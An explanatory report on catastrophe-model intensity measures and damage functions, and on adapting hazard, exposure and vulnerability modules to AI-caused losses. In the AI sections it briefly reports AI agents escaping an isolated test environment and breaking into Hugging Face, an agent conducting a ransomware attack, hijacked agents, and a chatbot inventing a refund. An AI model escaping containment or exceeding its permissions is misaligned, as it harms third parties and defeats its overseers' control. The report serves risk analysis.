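# Intensity measures and damage functions for AI hazards

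## How catastrophe models turn wind speed or shaking into losses

A catastrophe model is a computer program that estimates how much money disasters such as hurricanes, earthquakes and floods may cost, and how often such losses may occur. Insurers use these models to set prices and decide how much capital to hold, and banks and governments use them too. An intensity measure is the number, or set of numbers, that describes how strongly an event hits a given target, such as the wind speed at a warehouse or the shaking under a hospital. A damage function is the curve that converts this intensity into the share of the target's value that the owner loses. Modellers have both for wind and shaking, but neither has an agreed form for harm caused by AI systems.

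Until the early 1990s, much of the insurance industry based its estimates on past losses, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models*, a World Bank overview. The Actuary's *Insights* (2025), an article on the history of the models, describes a common rule of thumb of doubling the largest loss on record. That rule failed in August 1992, when Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about 16 billion dollars. They had typically reserved at most about 8 billion for such an event, and nearly a dozen became insolvent. Within days of the storm, well before adjusters had finished counting claims, the small modelling firm AIR Worldwide had estimated the insured loss at 13 billion dollars. The industry adopted similar models soon afterwards.

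### One storm, from the catalogue to the claim

Modellers split the calculation into four modules: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial terms. An invented storm shows how they connect.

The hazard module covers the source of harm and how often events of each strength occur. Because the historical record contains too few extreme events, the module uses a catalogue of simulated ones, numbering from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands according to the Financial Protection Forum. The catalogue covers a range of plausible events and does not forecast the next one. Suppose one storm has a rate of 0.02 per year, or once in 50 years on average. The model computes the storm's strongest gust at every site along its track. The resulting map, called the event footprint, shows which targets the event reaches and the intensity at each. At one site, which belongs to a mid-sized firm, the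 strongest gust is 45 metres per second (m/s), about 160 kilometres per hour.

The exposure module describes what stands at the site, in this case 10 million dollars' worth of buildings and stock, including details such as the construction type, the number of storeys and whether the windows have shutters. These details determine which damage function applies. A single model can contain tens of thousands of damage functions, according to The Actuary, because a brick office and a wooden house respond differently to the same wind.

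The vulnerability module converts the 45 m/s wind speed into a damage ratio, the loss divided by the value exposed, which runs from 0 to 1. The vulnerability curve (another name for the damage function) gives the expected damage ratio at each level of the intensity measure. If the curve for this kind of building gives 15% at 45 m/s, the firm can expect to lose 1.5 million dollars.

The firm's loss and the insurer's payment are different amounts. Verisk, one of the main vendors of these models, estimates the physical damage first, then applies the policy terms. Suppose the policy has a deductible of 1 million dollars, which the firm bears itself, and the insurer pays up to 5 million above that. Subtracting the deductible from the expected loss leaves the insurer with half a million dollars to pay. That figure is too low, for a reason found in the vulnerability module.

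### Fragility curves and vulnerability curves

Engineers often reach the vulnerability curve by way of a fragility curve, which gives the probability of reaching a stated level of damage at each level of the intensity measure. The usual formula, which Baker (2015), in *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis*, applies to the collapse of buildings in earthquakes, is

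$$P(\text{damage} \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(x/\theta)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the intensity at the site and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, that is, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The parameter $\theta$ is the median: the intensity at which the probability of damage is 50%. The parameter $\beta$ is the spread. Different buildings of one type, or the same building in different storms, reach the stated damage at different wind speeds, and $\beta$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of those speeds.

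For example, a type of building might have a median $\theta$ of 60 m/s and a $\beta$ of 0.25 for "extensive damage or worse". The probability of reaching that level at 45 m/s is $\Phi(\ln(45/60)/0.25) = \Phi(-1.15)$, or about 12%. It rises to 50% at 60 m/s and 81% at 75 m/s. About two thirds of such buildings reach extensive damage between 47 and 77 m/s. A larger $\beta$ flattens the curve. With $\beta$ = 0.5 and the same median, the probabilities at 45 and 75 m/s are 28% and 67%.

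The logarithm is a convention with some evidence behind it. Baker calls the lognormal form a common assumption that studies have found reasonable in a number of cases, and says that his fitting methods work with other shapes. A study of pylons that Cyclone Fani struck in 2019, *Fragility curves for power transmission towers in Odisha, India* (2021), compared five distributions on 100 generated damage datasets, and the lognormal had the smallest squared error in 98. (Baker advises against squared error for fitting data of this kind, so the margin may deserve less weight than it seems to.)

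A fragility curve contains no money. To get from it to a vulnerability curve, the modeller needs a fragility curve for each of several levels of damage and a typical loss for each level. OpenQuake's *Vulnerability Models*, part of the documentation for an open earthquake-risk program, uses four: slight damage costs 5% of replacement value, moderate 15%, extensive 60% and complete 100%. The expected damage ratio is then

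$$E[\text{damage ratio} \mid x] = \sum_i P(\text{state } i \mid x)\,\mu_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the typical loss in state $i$. The probability of being in exactly one state is the difference between two neighbouring fragility curves.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the same four loss ratios hold for wind and that the medians for slight, moderate, extensive and complete damage are 35, 45, 60 and 80 m/s, all with $\beta$ = 0.25. At 60 m/s the firm then has an 11% chance of slight damage, 37.5% of moderate, 37.5% of extensive and 12.5% of complete damage, with a small remainder for no damage at all. Weighting each by its loss gives 41%. The two curves diverge at other speeds too:

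| Gust at the site | Probability of extensive damage or worse (fragility) | Expected damage ratio (vulnerability) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 0.3% | 2% |
| 45 m/s | 12% | 15% |
| 60 m/s | 50% | 41% |
| 75 m/s | 81% | 67% |

A reader who reads the middle column as the share of value lost would understate the loss at 45 m/s and overstate it at 60 m/s.

The table gives averages, and individual outcomes scatter widely around them. At 60 m/s the standard deviation of the damage ratio, from the mix of states alone, is about 31 percentage points. The Actuary describes a roof tile that breaks loose from a neighboring building and shatters a window, so that wind enters and does far more harm than the same gust would otherwise have done. Two earthquakes with the same measured intensity also load a structure differently, because a single number does not capture everything about how the ground moved.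 OpenQuake's *Fragility Models* divides the spread into three parts: differences between ground motions, differences between nominally similar buildings, and uncertainty about where one damage state ends and the next begins. It sets the building part at 0.30 and the damage-state part at 0.30 to 0.40. Since the parts combine as the square root of the sum of squares, these two alone bring $\beta$ to at least 0.42, well above the 0.25 of the wind example. Engineers judge an intensity measure partly by how little of this scatter it leaves (efficiency) and by whether it makes other facts about the event unnecessary for the prediction (sufficiency).

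The scatter changes what the insurer pays. At 45 m/s the expected loss is 1.5 million dollars. Most often the firm has slight or moderate damage and the insurer pays nothing or half a million, but in about one case in eight the damage is extensive or complete and the insurer pays the full 5 million. The average payment over the damage states is about 0.8 million dollars, whereas subtracting the deductible from the mean loss gives only half a million. A model that applied the policy terms only to the average loss would underprice this contract by more than a third.

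### From one storm to a year of losses

Now imagine 1,000 mid-sized firms, each with 10 million dollars exposed, so that the whole portfolio is worth 10 billion. The average annual loss is

$$\text{average annual loss} = \sum_e \lambda_e \sum_k D(x_{ek})\,E_k$$

where $\lambda_e$ is the yearly rate of event $e$, $x_{ek}$ the intensity of that event at firm $k$, $D$ the vulnerability curve and $E_k$ the value exposed at that firm. In words: event rate times damage ratio times exposed value, summed over every firm and every event in the catalogue. The inner sum is the one that Ery and Koch (2026), in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond*, use for German windstorms.

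Three storms are enough to show the arithmetic, though a real catalogue contains far more. For simplicity, each storm hits every firm it reaches with the same gust, and the damage ratios come from the table above.

| Gust | Storms per year | Firms reached | Damage ratio | Loss per storm | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 0.1 | 200 | 2% | $40 million | $4 million |
| 45 m/s | 0.02 | 500 | 15% | $750 million | $15 million |
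| 60 m/s | 0.002 | 800 | 41% | $3,280 million | $6.6 million |

The total is about $25.6 million a year, or a quarter of one percent of the value exposed. Most of it comes from the storm that ranks in the middle for both frequency and severity.

An insurer needs the average annual loss to set a basic price, but the average doesn't show how large the loss can be in a single bad year, which is what bankrupted insurers in 1992. In the worst storm, 800 firms claim at once and the loss is 128 times the yearly average. Modellers therefore also report exceedance probabilities, the chance that losses in a year pass a given size. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, distinguishes the curve for the largest single event of the year from the curve for the year's total, since several storms can come in one season. In the three-storm example, the chance that a single storm costs 750 million dollars or more is about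 2.2% a year, a return period of about 45 years. Two portfolios with the same average annual loss can have very different exceedance curves, depending on how many firms each event's footprint covers.

### Magnitude at the source, shaking at the site

The $x$ in all these formulas is a quantity at the target, although people more often quote a quantity at the source. An earthquake has one magnitude, which measures its size, and many intensities, which measure the shaking at particular places. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) gives several examples in *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*. The Northridge earthquake in California had a magnitude of 6.7 and the Nisqually earthquake in Washington State 6.8, but Northridge shook the ground harder and over a wider area because it began 3 to 11 miles down, while Nisqually began 30 to 36 miles down. In the 1989 Loma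 Prieta earthquake, three stations at about the same distance recorded different shaking, weakest on bedrock and strongest on soft mud.

The hazard module uses magnitude to help estimate how often large earthquakes occur and how strong the shaking will be at each distance, but magnitude is a poor input to a damage curve. Some catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal when a disaster meets a stated condition, pay out based on an earthquake's magnitude or the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane. Ery and Koch warn that such quantities may not track actual losses closely enough, so an insurer could suffer losses and receive no payout, or the reverse.

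In Ery and Koch's German storm data, storm Jeanett in 2002 and storm Xaver in 2013 had almost the same national peak gust, 36.7 and 37.0 m/s, but Jeanett destroyed 0.012% of the insured value and Xaver 0.001%. A national peak is measured at only one site, so as a label for the whole storm it behaves much like a magnitude and doesn't show how many cities had gusts close to it. When Ery and Koch instead used the gust in each of 95 zones, weighted by the value in each zone, a simple power curve accounted for 93% of the variation in insured losses across 20 storms. They chose the curve's exponent, 7.8, using those same storms, which probably overstates the fit, although the exponent changed very little when they left out two storms at a time. With an exponent that high, a gust 10% stronger roughly doubles the damage, so small errors in gust speed cause large errors in the estimated loss.

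A measure of intensity at a site can't serve as independent evidence of how much damage to expect if someone inferred it from the damage itself. This can happen with the Modified Mercalli scale, which the United States uses for shaking. The scale is based on what observers see, such as rattling doors and broken dishes at low levels and increasing damage to buildings at higher ones. This also makes it more subjective than magnitude, as USGS points out in *What is the difference between earthquake magnitude and earthquake intensity?* Measuring the shaking with instruments at the site avoids inferring intensity from damage.

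The choice of $x$ depends on the peril. An article in The Actuary lists the energy of the hailstones for hail, flame length for wildfire, and water depth and current speed for flood. In each case physics connects the source to the site, and engineers can obtain the damage curve from claims, calculation or testing. The article says that terrorism, lawsuits and epidemics are likely to be harder to model because they depend on how people think and behave. It calls the rules that govern them "equations of notion", in contrast to the equations of motion for storms. Harm from AI systems belongs at least partly in this second group. The thousand firms could still each have 10 million dollars at risk, from an AI system that helps an intruder into their networks or from one that they have deployed themselves. The sum over events and firms would still work, but both the curve and $x$, the number that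 measures how hard the event hits one firm, would need replacements.

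## Dividing AI risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability

AI safety researchers already use the catastrophe modeller's division in a looser form. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write the risk from a given source of harm as

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

Hazard here means how severe and prevalent the source of harm is, exposure means how far people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability means how easily it damages them. For example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from towns, or reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

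They then sort AI safety research by the term it reduces. Robustness research, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. Monitoring, which detects misuse and hidden behaviour, reduces exposure. Alignment research, which tries to rid AI systems of dangerous goals and habits, reduces hazard. Work on the wider system around AI, such as curbing malicious applications, can reduce all three.

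Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and add that the "×" "merely indicates interaction". The terms act together, and work on any of them can lower the risk, but the sign doesn't mean that halving the vulnerability halves the risk or that the three terms are independent. Nor do the terms have units that would yield dollars. Hendrycks's 2024 version, which *The Missing Variable* (2025) reproduces, is closer to arithmetic. It multiplies probability, severity, exposure and vulnerability for each hazardous event, then adds up the results. It still treats severity and vulnerability as separate numbers, whereas the wind model combines them in a curve that gives the damage ratio at each wind speed. If vulnerability were fixed, a one-third increase in gust speed, from 45 to 60 m/s, would raise the damage ratio from 15% to 20%, but the curve gives 41%.

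Exposure also means different things in the two fields. Monitoring software can reduce exposure in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense, but a catastrophe modeller still counts 10 million dollars for the firm that uses it. If the software cuts an incident short, the modeller records the benefit in the intensity or the damage ratio. An extended version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's formula also divides by "ability to cope", so the risk grows without limit when nobody can recover. A damage ratio can't exceed 1, which suits insured property but can't represent the permanent, civilisation-wide losses that their paper is mainly about.

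### Where the four candidates belong

Proposals for an AI intensity measure usually draw on capability (what a system can do when someone uses it fully), autonomy (how far it acts without a person approving each step), breadth of deployment and safeguard strength. Whether each belongs in the hazard, exposure or vulnerability module depends on what bears the loss, and authors disagree about that. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023) defines vulnerability as a weakness inside the AI system and hazards as external to it. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), the exposed asset is the AI system together with its applications. Both choices suit someone protecting an AI system but work badly for estimating losses. When a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud a firm, the chatbot is unharmed, so the exposed asset has to be whatever loses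 value, which in the running example is the firm.

Capability belongs to the hazard module because it is a property of the source. Breadth of deployment belongs to exposure because it determines how many firms, and how much of their business, a failure can reach. Autonomy does not fit in a single module. When a criminal's tool works unattended, its autonomy is part of the source. When a firm lets its own agent work unattended, autonomy is a setting the firm has chosen at the site, and two firms running the same model may choose differently. The strength of the developer's safeguards belongs provisionally to hazard, between the model and the attempt, while the firm's own locks and checks belong to vulnerability.

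### Does capability behave like magnitude?

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call model capabilities "sources of risks, not risks themselves" and use capability scores as inputs to a risk model. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also treats capabilities as the hazard, and keeps the event (such as the release of a pathogen) and its consequences separate. He concedes that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

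Capability seems comparable to earthquake magnitude, because a model has one set of capabilities however many firms it affects. Test scores vary with the procedure, but magnitude estimates vary too. USGS explains that seismologists often report several slightly different values for one earthquake. Neither a test score nor a magnitude is enough on its own to determine the damage at a particular site. Seismologists also account for distance, depth and soil. A modeller of AI harm would similarly need to relate what a model can do to what reaches a given firm, accounting for who uses the model, with what tools and against whom.

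Earthquake magnitude describes a single event, whereas AI capability describes a standing system that may be involved in thousands of events or in none, and this difference affects the risk calculation. A geological fault is a closer counterpart to capability. USGS estimates that if the San Andreas Fault ruptured end to end, over about 1,400 kilometres with some 10 metres of slip, the earthquake would have a magnitude of 8.47. The fault's dimensions limit how large an earthquake can be, but they don't determine when the next one will happen or how large it will be. Capability probably limits the skill of a single AI-driven attempt in a similar way, but it doesn't determine how often attempts occur.

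That frequency depends on people. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) attributes how often attackers use an AI capability to both the model's technical abilities and external factors that govern adoption, and describes observed adoption as low. By July 2026, an AI agent had carried out a ransomware attack from reconnaissance to the encryption of a company database, in a documented case known as JadePuffer. A relation fitted to attackers' habits in early 2025 would already need refitting.

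*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattacks with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that the necessary steps succeed, and the damage per success. AI capability can affect several of these factors, and experts estimate the uplift, the gain that AI gives the attacker, from evidence such as benchmark scores. Multiplying the first two factors gives an event rate. None of the four is an intensity at the target, because the probability of success depends on both the attacker's skill and the target's defences. To recover the separate modules, a modeller would need one relation from capability to the event rate and another from capability to the force of the attempt at each firm.

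### Three kinds of event

The contents of each module depend on how AI causes the harm. The table covers three routes. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, a vendor of cyber catastrophe models, makes the same division into AI as a method of attack, as an actor and as a single point of failure (a technology on which many firms depend at once). The catalogue of 55 AI-related perils in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also has categories for human misuse, AI agents and systemic aggregation.

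| Event | Source | Intensity at one firm | Exposure | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI against the firm | Attackers and their tools | Skill and persistence of the attempts that reach the firm | Cash, data and revenue within an intruder's reach | Share lost to an attempt of given strength |
| The firm's own AI agent causes damage | A mistaken or hijacked agent | Number and size of harmful actions before someone stops it | Accounts, records and systems that its permissions cover | Share of the damage that nobody detects or reverses |
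| A shared AI supplier fails | Outage, faulty version or withdrawal | Hours without service, or share of wrong outputs | Revenue that depends on the service | Share of that revenue lost, given any fallback |

A single number for "AI strength" would mislead because AI can make criminal attacks worse in different ways. In January and February 2026, a financially motivated attacker used AI-assisted tools to compromise more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard company networks, in at least 55 countries. The attacker, whom Laux and colleagues describe as unsophisticated, found exposed login pages and weak passwords on a large scale rather than exploiting a flaw in the devices. AI mainly widened the footprint of this attack. At the engineering firm Arup, fraudsters used AI to imitate the chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call, and one employee made 15 transfers worth about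 25.6 million dollars. In that case, AI mainly raised the intensity of the attack at one site.

A measure of that intensity has to describe the attempt independently of its outcome. The number of devices compromised is unsuitable because it also reflects the victims' weaknesses, just as a Mercalli reading reflects damage to buildings. Attack volume should also be kept separate from intensity. The Casualty Actuarial Society's article *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* quotes an analyst who imagines an attacker going from 10 attacks a week to 100. If each attack is as skilled as before, the event rate rises tenfold and the intensity stays the same.

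When a firm's own agent does the damage, the source of the hazard and the site of the damage are in the same place. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the chance of default times the share lost times the amount owed. The agent version multiplies the probability of a harmful action by the severity of the harm and by a "blast radius", the records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach. Blast radius is a form of exposure, and it includes dormant permissions because an attacker who hijacks the agent can activate access that the firm never meant to use. Severity is a form of vulnerability because it depends on whether someone detects the action and can undo it.

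Autonomy affects risk through the probability of at least one harmful action, which grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. The paper claims that doubling the number of steps more than doubles this probability, which requires the risk per step to rise during the run. With a constant risk of 0.1% per step, the probability is 9.5% after 100 steps and 18.1% after 200, slightly less than double.

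Losses can also fall outside the firm running the AI. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot had invented. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. An exposure module that listed only the assets of the firm running the agents would have missed Hugging Face.

A supplier failure is the closest of the three to a storm because one source affects many sites, but being far from the source gives no protection. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurance broker's view that such failures lack the clear boundaries in space and time of natural catastrophes. Withdrawing a model can cause the same loss as a breakdown. Anthropic's model Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced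 its shutdown, according to Laux and colleagues, and it returned on 1 July. Every customer lost the same model for the same period, so the intensity hardly varied. Differences in loss would have come from how much each firm relied on the model and how quickly it could switch to an alternative.

How much firms rely on AI is hard to observe. CyberCube's outside scans can establish that a company uses a given model, but they can't easily show what for. The view that this route is important is also recent. In 2025 analysts at the broker Guy Carpenter reported, in the CAS article, that CyberCube and a rival vendor both thought AI's footprint too narrow to count as a single point of failure. By 2026 Laux and colleagues were describing thousands of organisations as relying on a handful of models. The later section on cyber footprints covers how modellers decide which firms such an event reaches.

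### Counting deployment twice

Mixing up the modules changes the answer in dollars. Take the thousand firms again, each with 10 million dollars exposed, and suppose that 100 of them use AI in a way that a certain event can harm. If the event costs each of them 5% of its value, the loss is

$$100 \times \$10\text{ million} \times 5\% = \$50\text{ million}.$$

When the number of AI-using firms rises to 200, the loss from the same event rises to 100 million dollars. Now suppose the modeller's intensity measure is an index of AI danger that includes breadth of deployment. The index also rises, the damage curve returns 10% instead of 5%, and the loss comes to 200 million dollars, so doubling deployment has quadrupled the loss.

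The error is easiest to see at one of the original 100 firms. Its expected loss has risen from $500,000 to $1 million because other firms bought the same software, although its own systems and the event are unchanged. A modeller can test any proposed component of an intensity measure by holding one firm fixed and checking whether the component changes what reaches that firm.

Wider deployment could still make the 200 million figure correct. Firms that adopt late may have weaker controls, or a failure that hits 200 firms at once may leave too few specialists for all the repairs. Wider deployment could also make the shared model a more attractive target, which would raise the event rate. Each of these effects needs its own evidence beyond the number of users.

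In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, expected loss is exactly the product of its factors as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it and the modeller fixes the unit of exposure, such as one request or one transaction. In the portfolio, the unit is one AI-using firm, so the damage ratio has to be that firm's ratio given the event.

### Where the modules run into each other

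The modules affect one another even if the modeller counts everything only once. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on which houses have shutters, so the storm catalogue can ignore the state of the houses. But attackers look for weak targets, so a firm's chance of being attacked depends on its vulnerability. Suppose that criminals make 50 attacks a year on the thousand firms, that 100 firms have weak passwords and lose 20% of their value when attacked, and that the other 900 lose 2%. If the attackers pick at random, about five attacks hit weak firms and the yearly loss is 19 million dollars. If they find the weak firms first, the loss is 100 million dollars, although the portfolio's average vulnerability is 3.8% in both cases.

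Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that what an attacker knows can change which defence is best. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut that toll to 100,000 for one attack, or to 200,000 for both. A defender using a standard analysis would expect attack B and spend the whole budget on it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he chooses B with probability 60% and otherwise falls back on A. By their calculation, defending only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the budget saves 576,000. The right probabilities therefore depend on what the attacker can learn. AI makes learning easier, and the FortiGate attacker used it to scale up reconnaissance.

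Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, which also blurs the separation between hazard and vulnerability. A model that finds software flaws for an intruder can find them for the firm that owns the software, so a rise in capability may raise the intensity of attacks and also shift the vulnerability curve downwards. Wind differs in this respect, since stronger gusts don't make buildings less vulnerable. Which effect is larger depends on whether attackers or defenders act first. Laux and colleagues report that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation is falling from months to hours, which favours attackers wherever firms take weeks to install repairs. A vulnerability curve fitted under one generation of AI models may therefore be wrong under the next, and modellers can't tell from capability scores alone whether it will overstate or understate the damage.

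Adoption is the hardest factor to confine to one module because it can change both exposure and vulnerability. Assa notes that exposure is often the fastest-changing part of a catastrophe model in practice. A firm that moves its customer service to an AI agent has more revenue that depends on the supplier. If it also dismisses the staff who could take over during an outage, it will lose a larger share of that revenue per hour. Suppose that 100 of the 200 AI-using firms have 2 million dollars each depending on the service and would lose 5% of it in a long outage, while the other 100 have 8 million each and would lose 25%. The total loss is 10 million plus 200 million, or 210 million dollars. Multiplying the averages (200 firms, 5 million dollars, 15%) gives only 150 million, because it ignores that the more exposed firms are also more vulnerable.

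This time the product is too small, because exposure and vulnerability rise together. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists the failure to adjust for such correlations among the faults of the formula that US agencies used to rank terrorist threats. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that this failure can even reverse the rankings. For the thousand firms, the remedy is to record how each one uses AI, use that record to set both its exposed value and its damage curve, and then add up the losses. However, the outside scans can't easily show what each firm uses AI for.

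## Two tests for an intensity measure: efficiency and sufficiency

The loss formulas don't specify which quantity to use as $x$. Earthquake engineers have many candidates, including the ground's peak acceleration, its peak velocity, how far the shaking would sway a simple oscillator with the building's natural period, and many combinations of these. Khosravikia and Clayton (2020), in *Updated evaluation metrics for optimal intensity measure selection*, mention a study that compared more than 70 measures for a concrete dam.

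Luco and Cornell (2007), in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, defined two criteria for choosing among candidate intensity measures. A measure is efficient if events of the same measured intensity cause nearly the same response. It is sufficient if, once the intensity is known, the earthquake's magnitude and distance don't improve the prediction of that response. They ran computer models of three buildings with moderate to long natural periods under two suites of earthquake records, one ordinary and one from sites close to the fault. They then used linear regression to evaluate several measures. One was relatively efficient and sufficient for all three buildings and both kinds of shaking.

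### How much scatter a measure leaves

Write $IM$ for the intensity measure and $D$ for the response. In this work $D$ is usually the drift, the sideways shift of one storey relative to the next divided by the storey's height. The regression is

$$\ln D = \ln a + b \ln IM + \varepsilon$$

so the median response is $a \cdot IM^{b}$, and the error $\varepsilon$ is the distance of each observation from that curve on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency is the standard deviation of the errors over $N$ observations:

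$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\varepsilon_j^2}$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the fewer observations the engineer needs. Near the middle of the data, the standard error of the fitted curve is about $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Getting a standard error of 0.1, or roughly 10% of the median, takes 16 observations if $\beta$ = 0.4 and 64 if $\beta$ = 0.8.

| $\beta$ | Two thirds of outcomes lie within a factor of | Observations for a standard error of 0.1 | Mean divided by median |
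|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 16 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 64 | 1.38 |
| 1.6 | 5.0 | 256 | 3.60 |

The last column matters because the regression gives a median, while a vulnerability curve gives a mean. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is $e^{\beta^2/2}$ times the median. An inefficient measure has a large $\beta$, so this correction can be larger than everything else in the estimate.

Efficiency matters more when modelling AI harm from real incidents than in earthquake engineering, because an earthquake engineer who needs 64 observations instead of 16 can run 48 more simulations, while the AI modeller has to wait for more incidents.

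A measure can be efficient for one kind of damage and poor for another. Bradley, Dhakal and colleagues, in *Prediction of Spatially Distributed Seismic Demands in Specific Structures*, tested five measures on a model of a ten-storey office building. Peak ground acceleration left the least scatter in floor acceleration. The sway of an oscillator with the building's period was the worst of the five for floor acceleration but the best for drift in the lower storeys. Similarly, a measure of AI attacks that predicts stolen money well may predict days of lost business poorly, so the modeller has to choose $D$ before choosing a measure.

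### Whether anything else about the event still matters

Let $Z$ stand for any other fact about the event, such as its magnitude. Sufficiency requires that

$$f(D \mid IM, Z) = f(D \mid IM)$$

that is, the whole distribution of the response at a given intensity stays the same whatever the value of $Z$. Without this property the answer depends on which records the engineer happened to use. If large earthquakes do more damage than small ones at the same measured intensity, and the records come mostly from small ones, the curve will be too low for a site that faces large ones.

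Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton describe the usual test in *Ground Motion Intensity Measures for Post-Earthquake Evaluation*. The engineer fits the regression above, then regresses the errors on $Z$. If the slope has a p-value below 5% (chance alone would produce a slope this steep less than one time in twenty), the measure is insufficient with respect to $Z$. Few measures pass every such test. All five that Bradley and colleagues tried were insufficient in at least one respect when used to predict every drift and floor acceleration in the building.

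Bradley and colleagues also noticed that the more efficient measures tended to be the more sufficient ones. They reason that a measure leaves little scatter when it correlates with most of the factors that affect the response, so knowing those factors separately adds little. But an efficient measure can still be insufficient. In Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton's study of 479 recorded responses from 150 real buildings in 35 earthquakes, most of them mild enough to leave the structure in or near its elastic range, peak ground acceleration was the most efficient measure for floor accelerations but was insufficient with respect to magnitude.

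The test has two weaknesses. Its result can change with the number of records, as Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton point out, and with few records it can easily miss a real trend. It also underestimates the effect of $Z$ when $Z$ is correlated with the intensity measure, because the first regression attributes part of that effect to the measure. The second regression then finds only a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the effect, where $r$ is the correlation between $Z$ and $\ln IM$. With $r = 0.9$, it misses about four fifths of the effect. This would be a serious problem for AI, where newer models usually have both higher scores and better tools.

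Bradley and colleagues avoided it by scaling all their records to the same intensity and then looking for trends in the response directly. Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton used a method from causal inference, reweighting the observations so that magnitude, distance and building properties no longer correlated with the intensity measure before they fitted the curve.

### Ranking measures in bits

Strict sufficiency is more than any practical measure is likely to achieve, since it would have to hold as much information about the response as the complete record of the shaking. Jalayer, Beck and Zareian, in *Information-Based Relative Sufficiency of Some Alternative Ground Motion Intensity Measures*, therefore compare measures with each other:

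$$I(D \mid IM_2 \mid IM_1) = E\left[\log_2 \frac{p(D \mid IM_2)}{p(D \mid IM_1)}\right]$$

For each ground motion, the engineer takes the probability density that each measure's regression gave to the response that occurred, and divides the density for $IM_2$ by the density for $IM_1$. The average base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the information gained, in bits, by knowing $IM_2$ instead of $IM_1$, so a positive value favours $IM_2$.

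They applied this to a model of a seven-storey concrete hotel in Los Angeles, using 30 real records and an oscillator measure at the building's main period as the reference. Peak ground acceleration gave 1.33 bits less information than the reference. This is almost the same as measuring efficiency in other units. When the spread is lognormal and the average runs over the records used for the fit, the formula reduces to $\log_2(\beta_1/\beta_2)$, so halving $\beta$ adds one bit. Here $\beta$ was 0.144 for the reference and 0.366 for peak ground acceleration, which gives −1.34.

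Unlike $\beta$, the second calculation accounts for the mix of magnitudes and distances expected at the site. Jalayer and colleagues averaged across 2,000 simulated ground motions with that mix. Peak acceleration used together with magnitude was 1.28 bits worse than the reference on the 30 records, but only 0.015 bits worse on the simulated motions. A measure that averages the oscillator response at the building's first two periods went from 0.34 bits worse than the reference to 0.54 bits better. The ranking of the measures therefore depended on which events the average covered.

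The measure that Luco and Cornell proposed came last both times. It assumes a structure that keeps its strength after yielding, but this hotel loses strength sharply after a small drift. Rudman and colleagues (2024) write in *The impact of the choice of intensity measure and seismic demand model* that engineers have had difficulty finding one measure that is best for every kind of earthquake risk assessment.

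### A measure needs a predictable rate

A catastrophe model also needs an estimate of how often each level of intensity will occur. Bradley and colleagues therefore require a property they call predictability, meaning that an equation can predict the measure from magnitude and distance. Without such an equation, nobody can compute the yearly rates that the loss calculation needs. They excluded a close relative of Luco and Cornell's measure on these grounds, since its prediction equations relied on an approximation that is inaccurate when uncertainty is large.

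Among measures that have an equation, the spread of the prediction also matters. For a magnitude 7 earthquake 18 kilometres away, the logarithmic spread was 0.56 for peak ground acceleration and 0.69 for the oscillator measure. The larger spread more than doubles the chance that the shaking exceeds three times its median, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

A more efficient measure is harder to predict, because more of the uncertainty about the loss moves into the hazard module. Suppose that, before an event, the logarithm of the loss has a total spread of 1, and that $b$ = 1. The variances add, so the measure has a spread of $\sqrt{1 - 0.16}$ = 0.92 if $\beta$ = 0.4, and 0.60 if $\beta$ = 0.8. The loss itself would be a perfectly efficient measure, but all the uncertainty would then be in the hazard module. Moving uncertainty there helps when hazard data are more plentiful than damage data. This is true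 of earthquakes, because instruments record shaking even where there are no buildings. Khosravikia and Clayton used a set of 4,500 recordings from Texas and its surroundings.

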